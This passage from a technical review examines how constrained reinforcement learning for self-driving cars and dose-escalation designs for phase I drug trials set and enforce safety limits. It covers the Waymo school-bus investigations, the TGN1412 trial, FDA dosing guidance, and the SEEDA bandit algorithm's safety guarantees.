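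Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the training was short, the runs were few and the traffic measures were simple. Tomashevskiy also assumes that a safe fallback exists. The simulator offers only a few actions, so the shield can compare them all, but a car with continuous steering and braking would need a more sophisticated search.

### Penalties for breaking traffic rules

A count of collisions does not cover most traffic laws. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) combined the Lagrangian method with rules written in linear temporal logic (LTL) in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their software translates each rule into an automaton, a small program that tracks what the rule still requires at each step of the drive. For "stop at a red light until it turns green", the automaton starts in a neutral state, switches to a waiting state when the car reaches a red light,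 and records a violation if the car moves off before the light turns green.

Each violation adds to the harm signal, and violations of more serious rules add more. The policy also receives the automaton's state as an input. Without that state, the policy's inputs would show a car standing at a junction but might not show whether it still had to wait.

The researchers trained the policy for 100,000 steps in a small town in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. They ran the training three times, each with a different random seed. The rules included limits on collisions, leaving the road and crossing into another lane. The researchers tried a strict limit of 0.02 and a relaxed limit of 0.1, but did not derive either limit from accident statistics or law.

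| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.26 ± 0.12 | 1% |
| Lagrangian method without temporal rules | 0.23 ± 0.09 | 8% |
| Shield | 0.27 ± 0.06 | 7% |
| Overriding dangerous actions, such as by hard braking | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 1% |
| Temporal rules, strict limit | 0.14 ± 0.11 | 8% |
| Temporal rules, relaxed limit | 0.17 ± 0.15 | 24% |

The two versions with temporal rules have the lowest collision rates. However, the difference between the strict version and the unconstrained policy is about as large as the variation between training runs, so with three runs it could be due to chance. Even the best policy completed less than a quarter of its route. In a separate count, the strict version averaged 154 collisions, compared with 8 for the unconstrained policy.

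The strict version also exceeded its limit. Its average harm at the end was 0.25, more than ten times the limit of 0.02, and the penalty weight had risen to only 0.03. With more training, the weight might have risen enough to enforce the limit. The relaxed version stayed within its limit of 0.1, with an average harm of 0.08.

Tightening the limit did not reliably reduce collisions. The collision rate was 0.23 with a limit of 0.001, 0.14 with 0.02, 0.27 with 0.05 and 0.17 with 0.1. Without the collision rule, the rate was 0.16, lower than in most versions that included it. These results suggest that random variation between runs was larger than the effect of the limit.

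Zhang and colleagues prove that training approaches a region around a stable solution. But part of their bound doesn't shrink with more training, so the region may be large. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular policy meets the limit.

### Highway and city tests

Yan and colleagues put more weight on the run-time check. Their policy chooses whether to speed up, slow down, keep the same speed or change lanes. The check calculates safe distances to the nearest vehicles in front and behind, in the car's own lane and the next one, assuming the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. It then looks up the permitted manoeuvres in a table. For example, if the gap in front is too short but the other three are safe, the car may only slow down or change lanes.

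A mask that blocks the action a policy would otherwise take can leave it with a poor choice. Yan and colleagues therefore trained 11 neural networks, each for a different set of permitted actions. If the first network selects a forbidden manoeuvre, the software switches to one trained to drive without it.

The method rewards the policy for speed only while it keeps its safe distances, and sets no limit on total harm. In the CARLA simulator, it had no collisions in 100 episodes of ordinary two-lane traffic. In a harder test, neighbouring cars sometimes forced their way into the lane as the automated car came close, and 7.1% of episodes ended in a collision. On roads with more than two lanes, the rate in such tests was 13.4%. The paper's conclusion that the method stays collision-free during both training and deployment is therefore true only of ordinary traffic.

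A safety check may guarantee little by itself. An older method goes through a single network's actions from best to worst and takes the first that passes a check. It also had no collisions in ordinary two-lane traffic, but it crashed in 62% of episodes when other cars forced their way in. If the check had caught every danger, how the method chose among the approved actions would not have mattered.

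The test conditions were also easier than those on a real highway. The car's top speed was 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the simulator supplied the exact positions and speeds of all vehicles, so there were no perception errors. At 6 m/s², the hardest braking in the simulation, a car needs about eight metres to stop from 36 km/h and 75 metres to stop from 108 km/h. The paper does not report how many times the researchers repeated the training.

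Hu and colleagues trained with five random seeds, in CARLA and in SUMO, a traffic simulator. Their harm signal is one for each collision or red light run. A group of neural networks predicts the harm a few steps ahead, including how other drivers will respond to the car's movements, and looks less far ahead when its predictions are uncertain. The Lagrangian penalty then applies to a combined risk:

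risk = 0.9 × predicted harm + 0.1 × uncertainty

Both quantities range from zero to one, and the limit on the average risk is 0.5. Hu and colleagues treat predicted harm as the probability of a violation. If the model were completely certain, the limit would allow a violation probability of up to 56%, which no road authority would accept. Training also applies a large fixed penalty to unsafe actions, which may have prevented more collisions than the limit did.

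In the tests, the method had a collision rate of 3% at two successive junctions in heavy traffic and 5% on the long route. A simple car-following formula that involves no learning also had a 3% rate at the junctions, but its rate on the long route was 32%. The method also succeeded more often than ten human drivers in a driving simulator, where the tests included sudden emergencies on a highway and a left turn with pedestrians crossing. Training still caused about 280 collisions on the long route, so nobody could do it in real traffic.

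All three studies include a Lagrangian method among their comparisons:

| Test | Collision rate, Lagrangian method | Collision rate, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, small town | 23% | 14% (strict limit) |
| Hu and colleagues, two junctions | 21% | 3% |
| Hu and colleagues, long route | 17% | 5% |
| Yan and colleagues, ordinary two-lane traffic | 3% | 0% |
| Yan and colleagues, forced lane changes | 62% | 7% |

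The new method performs best in each comparison, but researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than the ones they compare it with. The Lagrangian collision rates range from 3% to 62%, so a rate is hard to interpret without a description of the traffic. All of these rates are far too high for public roads. At 3% per trip, a car would collide about once every 33 trips.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

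Deployed self-driving cars can break even a simple rule. Throughout the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended, with exceptions for some divided roads. The rule is known, no violations are acceptable, and a camera on the bus can record any that occur.

In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its driverless cars passing a stopped school bus while children were getting off. According to the regulator, the car first stopped, then drove around the front of the bus. In November, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, including at least five times after Waymo said it had updated its software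 to solve the problem. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December to correct the software, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry in January 2026.

Waymo said that the car in Atlanta had approached from an angle at which the lights and stop sign were not visible. If so, a shield would not have helped, because it would have had no input showing that the rule applied. A car that stops and then sets off too early may have a different problem. The duty to stay stopped lasts until the bus switches off its signals, so the software has to keep track of it even when the car can no longer detect them. An automaton like those of Zhang and colleagues can do this, but a check based only on the current moment can't.

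The initial public explanations described a software fault and did not attribute it to reinforcement learning. Waymo's researchers have studied the technique, for example in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), which combines it with learning from human drivers. But this research doesn't show that reinforcement learning shaped how the cars behave near school buses, so the case isn't a test of constrained reinforcement learning.

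A limit on average harm could miss a fault that appears only in rare situations. A car that meets a stopped school bus on one trip in a thousand and passes it illegally every time would still satisfy a limit of one violation per hundred trips.

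## How dose-escalation trials set a toxicity limit and search for the dose

A phase I trial, the first trial of a drug in humans, tests which doses people can tolerate. Physicians usually choose three to ten dose levels in advance, according to *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials* (Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere, 2019). Investigators treat a few people at a low level, watch for side effects, and then decide whether to raise, repeat or lower the dose. Most phase I trials recruit healthy volunteers, but cancer trials recruit patients, partly because the drugs are too harmful for healthy people.

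Investigators choose each dose using the results so far, partly because trials are small. Another reason, Aziz and colleagues explain, is that dividing patients evenly among all the doses from the start would expose some to very high toxicity and give others doses too low to help them.

### What counts as a dose-limiting toxicity

The harm signal in these trials is the dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). Cancer trials commonly grade side effects from 1 (mild) to 5 (death), using criteria from the US National Cancer Institute. A typical protocol counts most side effects of grade 3 (severe) or higher as DLTs, with exceptions such as nausea that can be controlled with standard medication.

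The definition of a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) affects how toxic a dose appears to be. Suppose 20% of patients develop severe liver problems and another 15% develop only severe fatigue. The DLT rate is 35% if the protocol counts fatigue and 20% if it doesn't, so a 30% limit would exclude the dose only if the protocol counts fatigue.

To count, a side effect also has to occur within an observation window. Tydings (2024), in *CDER's Clinical Consideration for First-in-Human Trials*, a presentation for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends a window of at least one treatment cycle or one month. Its length should depend on the drug's safety profile and potential for long-term toxicity.

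The protocol must also specify which patients count. It might include only those who took at least 80% of their planned doses, because someone who took very little of the drug provides little evidence that it is safe. But if a patient stops halfway because of severe vomiting and the investigators replace that patient with someone who tolerates the drug, the group's record changes from one DLT in three patients to none in three. Tydings therefore counts patients who stop because of a side effect that is at least possibly related to the drug, however little they took. She lists overlooking toxicity in patients who don't qualify for the DLT count as a common mistake.

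### The target toxicity rate

The limit is the target toxicity rate, the acceptable share of patients with a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). Aziz and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 35%, and many trials use a figure between 20% and 33%.

These rates are high because the approach comes from chemotherapy. FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) explains that a small increase in chemotherapy dose often had a large effect, and that patients with a deadly disease and no effective alternative were willing to accept substantial toxicity.

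The toxicity limits come largely from the arithmetic of small groups. Under the traditional 3+3 rule, investigators accept a dose if one patient in six (17%) has a dose-limiting toxicity and reject it if two in six (33%) do. Later methods needed an explicit target, and statisticians chose values around that range. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher used 20% in 1990, and Babb, Rogatko and Zacks used one third in 1998. Neither figure came from measuring how much toxicity patients would accept in return for a given benefit.

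Trials also differ in whether they treat the target as an upper limit. Suppose the target is 30% and two doses have DLT rates of 20% and 32%. If the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the highest dose whose rate doesn't exceed the target, the first dose is correct. Aziz and colleagues instead define the MTD as the dose whose rate is closest to the target, which makes the second dose correct. Several of the methods below use their definition, so they can recommend a dose whose rate is slightly above the target even when every estimate is accurate.

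### The starting dose and the TGN1412 trial

Before anyone has taken a drug, the only evidence about safe doses comes from animals, laboratory experiments and similar drugs. One purpose of animal and laboratory studies of cancer drugs is to establish a safe first dose, according to draft guidance from the ICH, which harmonises drug rules internationally. For small-molecule cancer drugs, a common first dose is one tenth of the dose that is severely toxic to 10% of rodents, adjusted for body size.

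A trial in London in March 2006 showed how badly such a calculation can fail. TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero had developed to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The starting dose came from tests in monkeys:

1. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight without apparent harm.
2. Dividing by 3.1, the standard adjustment for the difference in size between these monkeys and humans, gives about 16 mg/kg.
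3. The usual tenfold safety margin reduces this to 1.6 mg/kg.
4. The company chose a still lower dose of 0.1 mg/kg.

Six healthy men received this dose. Suntharalingam and colleagues, who treated them, reported that all six had a violent immune reaction within 90 minutes and then developed organ failure. All survived, but some had lasting injuries.

The dose of TGN1412 was 160 times lower than the human equivalent of the dose monkeys had tolerated, but the monkeys' tolerance was a poor predictor of the human response. TGN1412 activates immune cells through a receptor called CD28. Eastwood and colleagues found in 2010 that the monkeys lack this receptor on a type of immune cell that carries it in humans. Testing more monkeys would have measured their tolerance more precisely but would not have revealed the danger to people.

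In 2007, the European Medicines Agency responded with guidance on first trials in humans. For high-risk drugs, it recommended basing the starting dose on the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect in people. Later calculations suggested that the London dose was enough to occupy about 90% of the target receptors, far more than a minimal effect would require.

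The agency also recommended waiting between doses for the first participants. The London team had started the infusions about ten minutes apart, which was too soon for the first man's reaction to warn them before they dosed the others. The agency revised its guidance in 2017, after a volunteer died in a trial of another drug in Rennes, France. When researchers in Russia tested the TGN1412 antibody again after the London trial, they started at one thousandth of the London dose and did not see the reaction the London volunteers had.

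The FDA published two drafts in 2026. One recommends using computer models of how a drug acts in the body to choose MABEL doses (FDA, *Phase 1 IND Guidance Documents*). The other would reduce animal testing for certain cancer drugs, including those with no binding or pharmacological activity in the animal (FDA, 2026). TGN1412 supports the argument that tests in an unsuitable species can mislead, but it also shows that a suitable one may be hard to find, because the drug did bind to the monkeys' version of the receptor.

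When a cancer trial starts at a very low dose, the first patients receive doses that probably can't help them. If the starting dose is a thousandth of the useful one, doubling it at each level takes ten steps to reach it. Some trials therefore treat only one patient at each of the first levels. An FDA draft of November 2026 recommends switching to larger groups, such as three patients, after a side effect of grade 2 (moderate) or higher, generally whether or not the investigators think the drug caused it. The source for this recommendation is The Priority Review's *FDA draft guidance sets out how early-phase solid tumor protocols should handle* (2026), a summary drafted by software and checked by an editor.

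### The 3+3 rule

The 3+3 rule needs no computer and no explicit target rate. It assumes only that toxicity doesn't fall as the dose rises. Investigators treat three patients at a dose and follow these instructions:

- If none has a DLT, they move up to the next dose.
- If one has a DLT, they treat three more patients at the same dose. They move up if none of the three has a DLT, and stop otherwise.
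- If two or three have a DLT, they stop.

When escalation stops, the dose below becomes the MTD, usually after six patients have received it.

Let p be the true DLT rate of a dose. The chance that three patients all avoid a DLT is (1 − p)³, and the chance that exactly one has a DLT is 3p(1 − p)². In the second case, three more patients have to avoid one, so:

chance of passing a dose = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

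| True DLT rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 |
| 20% | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.17 |

A dose that causes a DLT in half of patients therefore has about a one-in-six chance of passing, while a dose with a 20% rate fails nearly three times in ten. Both errors occur because the groups are small. If one of six patients has a DLT, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

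The chances multiply as the trial climbs. Suppose that five doses have true DLT rates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. If the MTD is the last dose to pass, without any further checks, the rule selects them with these probabilities:

| Dose | True DLT rate | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9% |
| 2 | 10% | 26% |
| 3 | 20% | 32% |
| 4 | 30% | 26% |
| 5 | 50% | 5% |
| None | – | 3% |

For a target toxicity rate of 30%, the rule finds the right dose in about a quarter of trials and stops at too low a dose in more than two thirds. The doses it selects have an average true toxicity rate of about 20%. Trials using the rule need only about 15 patients on average, which is part of its appeal.

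### The continual reassessment method

The 3+3 rule judges a dose only by the last few patients who received it. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher's continual reassessment method uses every patient's result to estimate the toxicity of every dose. Investigators first guess the DLT rate at each level. The method then assumes that a single number, a, adjusts all the guesses together:

estimated DLT rate at dose k = (guess for dose k)ᵃ

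At the start, *a* is about one and the estimates equal the guesses. Observing DLTs lowers *a*, which raises all the estimates, while observing patients without a DLT raises *a*, which lowers them. Shen and colleagues use the same type of curve for their trial model.

After each patient or small group, the method uses Bayes' rule to update the beliefs about a with the new results. The next patient receives the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target. The trial stops after a planned number of patients, and the same criterion selects the final dose.

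Suppose the guessed DLT rates for five doses are 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%, and the target is 30%. Three patients receive dose 1 and three receive dose 2 without any DLTs, but two of the three patients at dose 3 have one. With an exponential prior distribution for a, as in the 1990 paper, the updated average of a is about 0.81. The estimated rates become 9%, 15%, 27%, 38% and 57%. Dose 3 is still closest to the target, so the next patient also receives it.

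Many physicians would hesitate to give another patient a dose that has just caused severe side effects in two of three people. The method recommends it because three patients are weak evidence and the six patients without DLTs at lower doses also affect the curve. This is a sensible use of the data if the assumed curve is roughly right, but if toxicity rises sharply between doses 2 and 3, the good results at low doses make dose 3 look safer than it is.

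The original version could also start in the middle of the range, at whichever dose the investigators guessed was closest to the target. Later versions begin at the lowest level, don't skip untested doses and stop if even the lowest dose appears too toxic. These restrictions protect patients from a bad initial guess, which the method would otherwise correct only after some of them had suffered DLTs.

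### Escalation with overdose control

The continual reassessment method treats a dose with a toxicity risk five percentage points above the target as no worse than one with a risk five points below it. Babb, Rogatko and Zacks designed escalation with overdose control to penalize overdosing more heavily. Their method also assumes a curve that links dose to toxicity, with two parameters in the original version. It calculates a probability for each possible value of the MTD, and the next patient gets the highest dose whose probability of exceeding the MTD is at most a chosen figure, commonly 25%.

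For example, suppose the results so far suggest that the MTD is about 40 mg, with a standard deviation of 10 mg. Under a normal distribution, there is a 25% chance that the MTD is below 33 mg, so the next patient receives 33 mg. If further results reduce the standard deviation to 5 mg without changing the estimate, the dose rises to about 37 mg because the uncertainty has shrunk.

In the earlier example with two DLTs at dose 3, the same curve and prior give about a 49% chance that dose 3 exceeds the target rate and a 19% chance that dose 2 does. Overdose control therefore gives the next patient dose 2. Like the continual reassessment method, it usually stops after a planned number of patients.

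The method adds a second limit to the constraint. The first limit is the acceptable rate of harm at a dose, such as 30%, and the second is the acceptable chance, 25%, that a chosen dose exceeds the first. Someone has to choose both, and a stricter second limit means more patients receive doses too weak to help them. A 25% limit for each patient also doesn't rule out repeated overdoses, since the same mistaken assumption about the dose-toxicity curve can affect successive decisions.

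### The Bayesian optimal interval design

Both of these methods need software to choose each dose, and physicians may find the results hard to check. Liu and Yuan's Bayesian optimal interval design, published in 2015, reduces the decision to a table that investigators can print before the trial. It compares the observed DLT rate at the current dose with two boundaries:

- If the rate is at or below the lower boundary, the next group receives a higher dose.
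- If it is at or above the upper boundary, the next group receives a lower dose.
- If it is in between, the next group receives the same dose.

The boundaries come from three rates. θ is the target, θ₁ is a rate low enough to justify going up, and θ₂ is a rate high enough to justify going down. The defaults are θ₁ = 0.6θ and θ₂ = 1.4θ, which are 18% and 42% for a target of 30%. The lower boundary is the observed rate that fits θ₁ and θ equally well:

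lower boundary = ln[(1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ)] ÷ ln[θ(1 − θ₁)/(θ₁(1 − θ))]

The upper boundary is the rate that fits θ and θ₂ equally well:

upper boundary = ln[(1 − θ)/(1 − θ₂)] ÷ ln[θ₂(1 − θ)/(θ(1 − θ₂))]

For a 30% target, the boundaries are about 0.236 and 0.358. They lead to these decisions:

| Patients at the current dose | Go up if DLTs are | Stay if DLTs are | Go down if DLTs are | Also exclude the dose if DLTs are |
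|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 or more | 3 |
| 6 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 or more | 4 or more |
| 9 | 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 or more | 5 or more |
| 12 | 0 to 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or more | 7 or more |

The last column gives a separate safety rule. If the probability that a dose's toxicity rate exceeds the target is above 95%, the trial permanently excludes that dose and all higher ones. The trial stops if this happens at the lowest dose, and otherwise after a planned number of patients. The design assumes no particular dose-toxicity curve during the trial. At the end, it adjusts the observed toxicity rates so that they never fall as the dose rises, then selects the dose whose adjusted rate is closest to the target.

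The first two rows show that, with groups of three, the interval design moves up after no DLTs in three patients or one in six, as the 3+3 rule does. If a new dose has a true DLT rate of 50%, both designs therefore have the same 0.17 chance of moving to a higher dose within the first six patients. They differ mainly in how they respond to bad results. After two DLTs in six patients, the 3+3 rule ends escalation, but the interval design treats more patients at the same dose. The interval design can also move back up after moving down.

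With two DLTs among the first three patients at dose 3, the four methods would act as follows:

| Method | Next step |
|---|---|
| 3+3 rule | Stop escalating, with dose 2 as the provisional MTD |
| Continual reassessment | Treat the next patient at dose 3 |
| Overdose control | Treat the next patient at dose 2 |
| Interval design | Treat the next group at dose 2 |

### Accuracy and overdosing in simulations

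Statisticians compare these methods by simulation, because in a real trial nobody knows the true DLT rates. Babb, Rogatko and Zacks found that overdose control overdosed fewer patients and caused fewer DLTs than a version of the continual reassessment method, while estimating the MTD about as accurately. Overdose control also treated more patients at the best dose than four step-by-step rules did.

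Liu and Yuan found that the interval design selected the MTD about as often as continual reassessment on average, with a substantially lower risk of treating patients at doses that were too weak or too toxic. In 2018, Zhou, Yuan and Nie compared designs more broadly and reached a similar conclusion about interval-type designs. Such comparisons can also count the simulated trials in which a large share of patients received an overdose, since an average over all trials would hide them.

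Each of the three studies has an author who also helped develop one of the designs that performed well in it. The results also depend on the invented toxicity rates, since the MTD is much easier to find if the doses on either side have rates of 10% and 60% than if they have rates of 25% and 35%. The 3+3 rule often stops after about 15 patients, while the other designs may use 30, so a fair comparison has to separate the benefit of a better method from that of a larger trial.

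The FDA accepts both types of method. Tydings lists rule-based and model-based escalation as options, and in 2021 the agency designated the interval design as fit for purpose for finding the MTD. But the value of even a perfect method depends on how useful the MTD is.

### Why the limit is disputed

A short observation window misses late harm. Suppose that 30% of patients eventually have a severe side effect, but only half of them have it within the first month. A one-month window would then show a rate of 15%, and the dose would pass the 3+3 rule with a probability of 0.81 instead of 0.49. A longer window would catch more cases, but waiting six months after every group would make most trials impractically slow. Cheung and Chappell's time-to-event version of continual reassessment, published in 2000, gives partial weight to patients who are still under observation. A patient halfway through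 the window without a DLT provides about half as much evidence of safety as one who has completed it. Investigators can then use a longer window without stopping recruitment, although some patients may receive a higher dose before late effects have appeared.

A DLT count also leaves out mild but persistent side effects, so a dose can have a DLT rate of zero even if it gives most patients mild diarrhoea every day for a year. Many newer cancer drugs are targeted therapies, which act on a particular molecular pathway, and patients may take them for months or years. FDA gives the example of grade 1 or 2 diarrhoea, which can make it hard for a patient to keep taking a drug for long periods.

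The third objection concerns the benefit. Using the MTD makes sense if a higher dose always works better, which was a common assumption for chemotherapy. A targeted drug may stop gaining effectiveness once it has occupied nearly all of its target molecules. Consider a drug with these rates:

| Dose | Patients with a DLT | Patients whose tumour shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 40% |
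| 3 | 20% | 41% |
| 4 | 30% | 41% |

With a 30% target, every method above searches for dose 4. But dose 2 helps almost as many patients and causes a third as many DLTs. Lowering the target to 10% would select the right dose here, but only by luck, because toxicity data can't show where the benefit levels off. The trial therefore has to measure benefit as well as toxicity.

Some trials end without reaching the drug's MTD. The lung-cancer drug sotorasib caused no DLTs in its first trial at daily doses up to 960 mg, and the company used that highest dose in later trials. The FDA approved 960 mg in 2021 but required a comparison with 240 mg. Tumours shrank in about 33% of patients on the higher dose and 25% on the lower one, and the FDA kept the dose at 960 mg. The case supports testing several doses before approval, but it doesn't show that the lower dose would have been better.

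### Project Optimus and the 2024 guidance

The FDA began Project Optimus in 2021 to change how companies choose the doses of cancer drugs. FDA's *Project Optimus* warns that a poorly chosen dose can add toxicity without any benefit, or force patients to stop taking a drug that was helping them. Mark Ratain of the University of Chicago told Precision Oncology News that regulators previously "gave oncology a pass" on dose selection because new drugs were urgently needed and because of a mistaken belief that more was better.

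In its final guidance of August 2024, the FDA recommends comparing several doses before it approves a drug, ideally by randomly assigning patients to them. It wants companies to compare how many patients interrupt treatment, reduce the dose or stop because of side effects, and to consider asking patients about their symptoms. It also suggests adding patients at promising lower doses while escalation continues, which helps show whether those doses already work.

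These comparisons don't need to prove that one dose is better. If 40 patients receive each of two doses and the response rates are 33% and 25%, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points. A trial this size can detect a clearly worse dose, but it can't establish that two doses are equally good.

The guidance recommends setting stopping rules in advance but doesn't give a new target rate to replace the old one. The FDA says the acceptable percentage and type of toxicity depend on the drug, the disease and the stage of development, so the trial's designers still have to choose the rate. The recommendations aren't binding, although the FDA can put a trial on hold if the dose exposes patients to unreasonable risk.

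Citeline's *US FDA Cancer Drug Dosage Optimization Guidance Will Increase Exposure To Ineffective* reports that the National Cancer Institute objected to the draft guidance because it would enrol more patients at several dose levels before anyone knew whether the drug worked. If ten drugs each need 60 additional patients and only one drug proves effective, 540 of the 600 patients will have helped to optimise doses of drugs that fail. The FDA replies that postponing the dose comparison until after approval could expose far more people to a poorly tolerated dose, and that such trials are harder to complete once a drug is on the market. Both concerns are legitimate, and which matters more depends on how many early drugs fail and how many patients will take those that succeed. Waiting for the first signs of benefit before starting the comparison would reduce the number of patients exposed to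 ineffective drugs.

### Guidance in 2026

By late 2026, the FDA had finished its guidance on choosing cancer doses but was still consulting on several related subjects. FDA's list and its pages for the individual documents give the following status:

| Subject | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive trial designs | Final | December 2019 |
| Choosing doses of cancer drugs | Final | August 2024 |
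| Bayesian methods | Draft | January 2026 |
| Animal studies for certain cancer drugs | Draft | May 2026 |
| Using models in drug development | Final | June 2026 |
| Computer models for choosing first human doses | Draft | June 2026 |
| First trials of drugs for solid tumours | Draft | November 2026 |

Every dose-escalation trial is adaptive in the sense that it changes course as results arrive, under rules its designers set in advance. FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) concentrates on decisions that come after dose escalation. It covers using Bayesian statistics to draw a trial's main conclusions about effectiveness and safety, including how to borrow data from earlier trials. Borrowing could also help a small dose-finding trial, but if the earlier patients were healthier than the new ones, it would make a dose look safer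 than it is.

The November draft on solid tumours, FDA's *Early-Phase IND Protocol Recommendations for Solid Tumors* (2026), deals most directly with setting the toxicity limit. According to The Priority Review, it calls for an escalation method specified in advance and a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) window of at least one cycle. The draft lets companies choose between rule-based and model-based escalation, so a trial may still use the 3+3 rule. FDA labels the draft "not for implementation" and asks for public comments by 11 January 2027.

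## Learning algorithms that allocate doses in early trials

The 3+3 rule, continual reassessment and the interval design choose doses based on side effects alone, so they aren't designed to find the dose that helps patients most. A multi-armed bandit algorithm can use data on both side effects and benefit. William Thompson studied the first bandit problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind. If one of two treatments looks better so far, giving it to the next patient is probably best for that patient, but the trial then produces less evidence about the other treatment, which may be better.

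Choosing among doses involves the same conflict, but with less data and slower results. Bandit algorithms that choose advertisements for websites can learn from millions of visitors, while most early drug trials have fewer than 100 participants. If tumours take two months to respond and the algorithm waits for each result before choosing the next dose, a trial of 36 patients takes six years. Treating patients in groups of three shortens this to two years, but the algorithm then receives results only 12 times.

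The main difference is that exploration can injure people. Many bandit algorithms begin by trying every option, which is harmless with advertisements but not with doses. But doses are ordered, so a severe side effect at 20 mg is also a warning about 40 mg, and researchers can learn about a dose without giving it to anyone.

### How SEEDA chooses a dose

Shen and colleagues' algorithm, Safe Efficacy Exploration Dose Allocation (SEEDA), uses the toxicity curve from continual reassessment, in which a single exponent, a, adjusts all the investigators' guesses. A larger a means lower toxicity at every dose. The algorithm assumes no curve for the benefit. For each new patient, it works as follows:

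1. For each dose, it finds the value of a that best fits the share of patients with a DLT. It averages these values, giving more weight to doses that more patients have received.
2. It adds a margin, α, to this average. The margin shrinks as the number of patients grows.
3. It admits every dose whose toxicity, calculated with the increased a, is within the limit.
4. It scores each admitted dose by the share of patients it has helped plus √(c ln t / N), where t is the number of the current patient, N is the number of patients who have received the dose and c is a constant.
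5. The patient receives the dose with the highest score.

The second part of the score is larger for doses that fewer patients have received. Suppose 30 patients have entered the trial and c is 2. One dose has helped five of ten patients and scores 0.50 + 0.82 = 1.32. Another has helped one of three patients and scores 0.33 + 1.51 = 1.84, so the next patient receives the second dose even though its results so far are worse.

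Shen and colleagues describe the admitted doses as satisfying the toxicity constraint "with high confidence". But adding a margin to the parameter *a* lowers the calculated toxicity, so doses qualify more easily. Suppose the estimate of *a* is 1, the margin is 0.5 and the limit is 30%. A dose with an estimated toxicity of 40% then counts as 25% and qualifies. A cautious algorithm would subtract the margin, so even a dose with an estimated toxicity of 20% would count as 45% and fail.

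The optimistic margin is meant to keep the algorithm from excluding a good dose. The proof that SEEDA loses little benefit depends on this.

### What the theorems guarantee

Shen and colleagues prove that regret, the number of extra patients the best safe dose would have helped, grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of patients, n. The main part of their bound adds up the following term for every safe dose that is worse than the best one:

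c ln n ÷ (benefit of the best dose − benefit of this dose)

Logarithms grow slowly, so a trial ten times as large has much less regret per patient. In a small trial, however, the bound is of little use. If the best dose helps 60% of patients, another helps 40%, c is 2 and the trial has 36 patients, the term is about 36 patients, although giving everyone the worse dose would lose only about seven responses.

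A second result limits the expected number of patients who receive a dose above the limit. The bound does not depend directly on n, and Shen and colleagues describe it as a constant. Its size matters, though, and so does the margin's. Consider six doses with true toxicities of 5, 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70%, a limit of 30% and guesses that happen to be exactly right. With δ, the permitted chance of error, at 5%, the exponent that the paper's supplement suggests and a scaling constant of one, the margin is:

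α = 6 × (ln 240 ÷ 2t)^(1/3)

After 36 patients, α is about 2.5, so the 70% dose counts as 28% and still qualifies. The 50% dose qualifies until the trial has treated nearly 1,500 patients. The bound on the number of overdosed patients is about 2,200. The scaling constant would probably be larger in practice, which would make these numbers worse.

Logarithmic regret requires δ to shrink in proportion to 1/n. A smaller δ increases the bound on overdosed patients, so that bound also grows with the logarithm of n.

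These guarantees assume that one number can correct all the guesses. A sharp jump in toxicity between two doses breaks this assumption, as it does in continual reassessment, and the algorithm can detect the jump only from harm to patients at the higher dose.

### Giving every dose once

SEEDA's scores require at least one result per dose, so it begins by giving each dose to one patient. In the example with six doses, this means two patients receive the doses with 50% and 70% DLT risks before any safety check. The chance that at least one of them has a DLT is 85%. If the trial treats patients in groups of three and gives each dose to one group, six patients receive these two doses.

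This also contradicts the theorem on average toxicity. According to Shen and colleagues, for any number of patients, the average toxicity rate of the doses given exceeds the limit by no more than an arbitrarily small amount, with probability at least 1 − δ. But the average rate over the first six patients is certain to be 30.8%, above the 30% limit. The proof covers only doses that the algorithm picks from its admitted set, and the algorithm didn't pick the first six that way.

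In *Safe Exploration in Dose Finding Clinical Trials with Heterogeneous Participants*, Chien, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) list SEEDA among the methods with an unsafe initial period and write that such methods "cannot be used in practice".

An obvious repair is to start at the lowest dose and move up one level at a time until the first DLT. In the example, this greatly reduces the expected number of patients who receive a dose above the limit during the initial phase:

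| Initial phase | One patient per dose | Three patients per dose |
|---|---|---|
| Every dose in turn | 2 | 6 |
| Escalation until the first DLT | 0.72 | 0.37 |

Larger groups make escalation safer because three patients can show toxicity at each dose before anyone receives the next one. A trial can still reach the 50% dose without a single DLT.

Escalation alone doesn't make the later doses safe, because an algorithm that keeps its optimistic margin can still choose a toxic dose as soon as escalation reaches it. A guarantee against overdosing requires subtracting the margin and assuming that the lowest dose is safe. With the formula above, the trial would then have to treat more than 5,000 patients before it could admit the second dose, even though that dose's true toxicity is only 10%. Less conservative statistics would reduce this number, but proving safety would still conflict with moving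 to higher doses.

Escalation would also change SEEDA's regret guarantee, because the proof relies on every safe dose being available from the start. The bound would have to include the benefit lost while the dose is still being raised. If escalation stops below the best dose, regret grows in proportion to the number of patients.

### SEEDA's simulated results

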